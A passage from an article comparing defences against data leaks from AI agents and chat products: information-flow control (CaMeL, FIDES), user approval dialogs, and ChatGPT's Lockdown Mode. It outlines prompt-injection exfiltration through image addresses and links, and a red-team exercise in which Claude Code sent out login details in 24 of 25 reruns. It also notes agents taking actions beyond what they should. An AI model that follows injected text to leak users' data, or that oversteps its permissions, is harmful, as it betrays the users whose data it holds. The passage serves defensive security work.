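The agent therefore cannot send the reply to Marco without asking. This rule prevents a leak even though nobody has attacked the agent. If Priya had copied Marco in on the original email, the agent could have replied to him on its own.

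The same calculation can decide whether a chat page may load an image. As before, let *K*(*h*) be everyone who can learn the contents of an address sent to host *h*. Let *R* be everyone allowed to read all the data that influenced the answer. The page may load the image only if

*K*(*h*) ⊆ *R*

which means that everyone in *K*(*h*) is also in *R*. An unknown host could pass the address on to anyone, so its images may load only when the whole context is public. A user who asks about birds would still see pictures from the web. After the user uploads a medical report, the page would show only text.

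Microsoft suggests this treatment for displayed links, which developers can model as public channels, but exempts links to hosts on a list of permitted sites. A developer who uses that exemption has to trust those sites again, and Superhuman's list shows how a reputable site can fail.

Developers also have to decide what they want to prevent. Microsoft's sample rule for messages in Teams lets a message through if the agent has read only trusted text, even when some recipients were not allowed to see the data. This stops strangers from stealing data and lets the user share it freely. But a similar rule for images would allow the map to the clinic, because that conversation contains no hostile text.

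### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025 applied this method to language models. One is CaMeL, from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, in which a model turns the user's request into a short program before seeing any untrusted text. Separate software runs the program, records where each value came from and checks each tool call against the rules before making it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's system FIDES, which addresses the main weakness of labels, that they spread. Once an agent reads one untrusted email, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the rules may stop it from finishing an ordinary task.

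FIDES avoids this by storing the email's text in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. The model can still save or forward the email by passing that name to another tool, and the software fills in the text when it runs the tool.

Some requests depend on what the text says, such as asking an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. For these, FIDES can give the text to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed form. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, so hostile text can do little to influence what happens next.

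The labels and rules also have to be right. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a mathematical language for such agents and reports several gaps in CaMeL's protection. The paper's own agent, tested on banking tasks, needed weaker protection for some types of task, but the language requires the programmer to state each exception openly, so a reviewer can find it.

### The cost in completed tasks

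Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work. FIDES stopped every attack in the set when it had suitable rules. With the rules switched off, practical attacks succeeded against every system they tested, including FIDES, so hiding text from the main model was not enough by itself.

Under the same rules, FIDES completed on average 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. With the rules off, its extra steps reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. These figures show that FIDES works better than a basic agent under strict rules, but not how much the rules reduce the number of tasks completed.

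Three studies help with that question. *SPA* (2026) tests an agent that plans its steps in advance, with and without flow control. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares the FIDES rules with a different set of rules based on where data came from. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that helps an agent continue its task after a rule blocks a step.

| Study | Version | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
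|---|---|---|---|
| *SPA* | Without flow control | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| *SPA* | With flow control | 29.0% | None in 949 runs |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | FIDES rules | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | Rules based on data's origin | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| *APPA* | Controls that let attacks through | 90.0% to 92.5% | 30.0% to 39.5% |
| *APPA* | Flow control with recovery | 88.0% to 90.0% | None in 600 runs |

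Flow control added little protection in the SPA test because the agent already resisted almost every attack. It stopped the four attacks that still succeeded, but the agent completed 24 percentage points fewer tasks. The rules rejected about 53% of the agent's plans, usually because a plan passed the output of an untrusted tool to a more sensitive one. Legitimate tasks often require this, such as paying an invoice that arrived by email.

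The second study suggests that much of the loss in completed tasks comes from the choice of rules. The agent completed almost twice as many tasks under the rules based on data's origin as under the FIDES rules. The rates of successful attacks differed by 0.3 percentage points, about the same as the measurement uncertainty.

APPA's results are the most encouraging, with a loss of only a few percentage points and no successful attacks on any of the three models tested. Even so, zero successes in 600 independent runs would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.5%. The study left out AgentDojo partly because the newest models already resist its attacks without a defence, which leaves a defence nothing to improve. Completion rates from the three studies are not directly comparable because the tasks and models differ. None of these figures measures leaks through images or links in an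 answer.

Flow control also needs more computing. In rough estimates from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), FIDES with GPT-4o cost 34% to 81% more than a simpler form of flow control, depending on the group of tasks. The same paper presents PRUDENTIA, which plans ahead to run into the rules less often. With OpenAI's o4-mini, it averaged 7 to 12 turns per task, compared with 3 to 8 for FIDES.

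Few people use these systems yet. In May, Microsoft (2026) added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot also has experimental support, but its built-in rules cover only selected tools from one source.

### Asking the user

Both OpenAI's rule and flow control can lead the system to ask the user what to do. In a dialog titled "Check this link is safe", OpenAI tells the user that the link is unverified and may share conversation data with another site. The dialog shows the address and lets the user copy or open the link. Unlike an ordinary link, the dialog lets the user see the possible effect before deciding whether to open it.

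But people pay less attention to such questions the more often they see them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests.

The 93% figure does not prove this by itself. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9%. The share of harmful requests that users approve would be much better evidence. Anthropic also found that experienced users automatically approved actions about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often while it was working. Some of them may have changed how they supervise the agent rather than stopped supervising it. Interrupting works for a long coding task, but an image request takes a fraction of a second, so the user can't stop it in time.

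Asking fewer questions makes each one more useful. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that blocks network access by default, permission requests fell by 84%. OpenAI's rule also reduces interruptions, because public addresses load without a warning. OpenAI rejected a strict list of permitted sites partly because frequent warnings would teach people to click through them.

Software can also answer the routine questions in the user's place. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and Anthropic reports that it catches about 83% of the actions in which the agent goes further than it should. Missing about one in six may be acceptable for small mistakes in a program but not for medical records.

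A dialog also has to appear before the action it asks about. Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code processed files from a downloaded project before asking whether the user trusted it. Anthropic fixed each flaw by postponing the processing until the user had agreed. Chat pages likewise have to ask before they load a picture.

Users also need to understand what they are being asked to approve. Anthropic expects programmers to be able to judge a command, but it does not expect this of the office workers who use Cowork, so it gives them fixed limits. For most people, a long web address is at least as hard to interpret as a command. Microsoft suggests that dialogs state where untrusted data came from and what the agent would share with whom. A message such as "This will send your sales figures to Marco" is easier to judge than an address full of symbols.

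Even a clear question does not help if an attacker has already convinced the user. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request for help, and the employee ran the attached instructions in Claude Code. When Anthropic reran the instructions 25 times, Claude sent out login details 24 times. Someone who has decided to help a supposed colleague will probably also approve the steps. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment, such as blocked network access, would stop this kind of attack.

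### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode applies such limits to ChatGPT, whether or not the model recognises an attack. OpenAI introduced it on 13 February 2026 for organisations, including companies, schools and healthcare providers, and began extending it to personal and small business accounts on 4 June.

OpenAI's help page for the mode describes these restrictions:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
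|---|---|
| Web browsing | Only stored copies of pages, which may be old or missing |
| Images in answers | May not appear, and ChatGPT cannot fetch them from the web |
| Deep research, which searches many sources and writes a report | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Off |
| Code in Canvas | Cannot contact the network, even with the user's approval |
| Files from the web | ChatGPT cannot download them for analysis |
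| Connected apps | Restricted on personal accounts, and up to administrators in larger organisations |

Users can still upload their own files and generate images, and ChatGPT's memory still works. They mainly lose current information and the ability to delegate work. Someone planning a trip might get last month's train times and no photographs of the hotel, and would have to make the bookings themselves.

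Stored copies stop browsing from leaking the remaining bits. When ChatGPT reads OpenAI's own copy of a page, the page's host receives no request, so the choice of page reveals nothing to the host. Under the public-address rule, the host would still receive a request.

Hostile text can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file, and it could make an answer wrong even if no data leaves the chat. OpenAI also warns on the help page that it cannot guarantee against leaks, which might come through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. Check Point demonstrated one such gap with pop-up windows, which the mode did not restrict until September 2026.

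Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off apps in big organisations, which makes apps the largest exception there. OpenAI advises administrators to allow only apps they trust, and not to let even those write data if the administrators cannot tell who will see the result. Reading data through a trusted app is less risky, but it gives the model more private data that an attacker could try to extract. Lockdown Mode does not restrict Codex's network access, so a company that handles sensitive code has to configure Codex separately.

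OpenAI at first said that the mode was for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people did not need it. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, later recommended it to people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they have. A journalist with confidential sources or a lawyer with clients' files would fit this description. Either could turn the mode off for a single chat, for example to look up a restaurant.

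Willison (2026) welcomed the mode but inferred that if ChatGPT needs a special setting to block determined attempts to steal data, its default settings do not robustly protect against them. OpenAI supported this inference in its announcement by acknowledging that some network features carry risks that the industry has not fully addressed. It now labels several of these features "Elevated Risk" in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex, and plans to remove each label once its protections are good enough.

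Users cannot tell from the inference which default feature is weak, because Lockdown Mode restricts images, agents, apps and browsing together. The public-address rule already limits what an image can leak in an ordinary chat. Agents and apps may account for more of the remaining risk, because they can send messages and change files in normal use.

### Choosing between the defences

| Defence | What it guarantees | What it covers | What it costs |
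|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public-address rule | An address that loads automatically was already public | Features that use the check | Warnings about new and personal addresses |
| Anthropic's fetch rule | The model cannot make up an address | One tool | Claude cannot build addresses or, in its own chat, follow links from fetched pages |
| Information-flow control | Private data cannot reach the wrong reader through a checked action, if the labels and rules are right | Actions with labels and rules, so far mostly in experimental products | A loss of a few to 24 percentage points in completed tasks, and more computing |
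| Asking the user | Nothing leaves without approval, but the approval may be careless | Any action the developer includes | Interruptions and fatigue |
| Lockdown Mode | No live requests from ordinary browsing | ChatGPT, with exceptions for some apps and none of Codex | Live web pages, web images, research and agents |

The public-address rule offers the best balance for an ordinary chat product. It removes almost all the capacity of a free-form address, and most users will notice it only when a warning appears. It works best in the shared software that displays every answer, so that developers don't have to add it to each new feature.

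A hospital's assistant needs stronger protection than this, because one bit can reveal a diagnosis. Its developers could show answers as plain text whenever a patient's record is in the context, and allow pictures and links in other chats. This is flow control with two labels. It avoids much of the loss of usefulness measured in the agent studies, because the assistant can still read the record and answer questions about it, and only loses the ability to display outside content.
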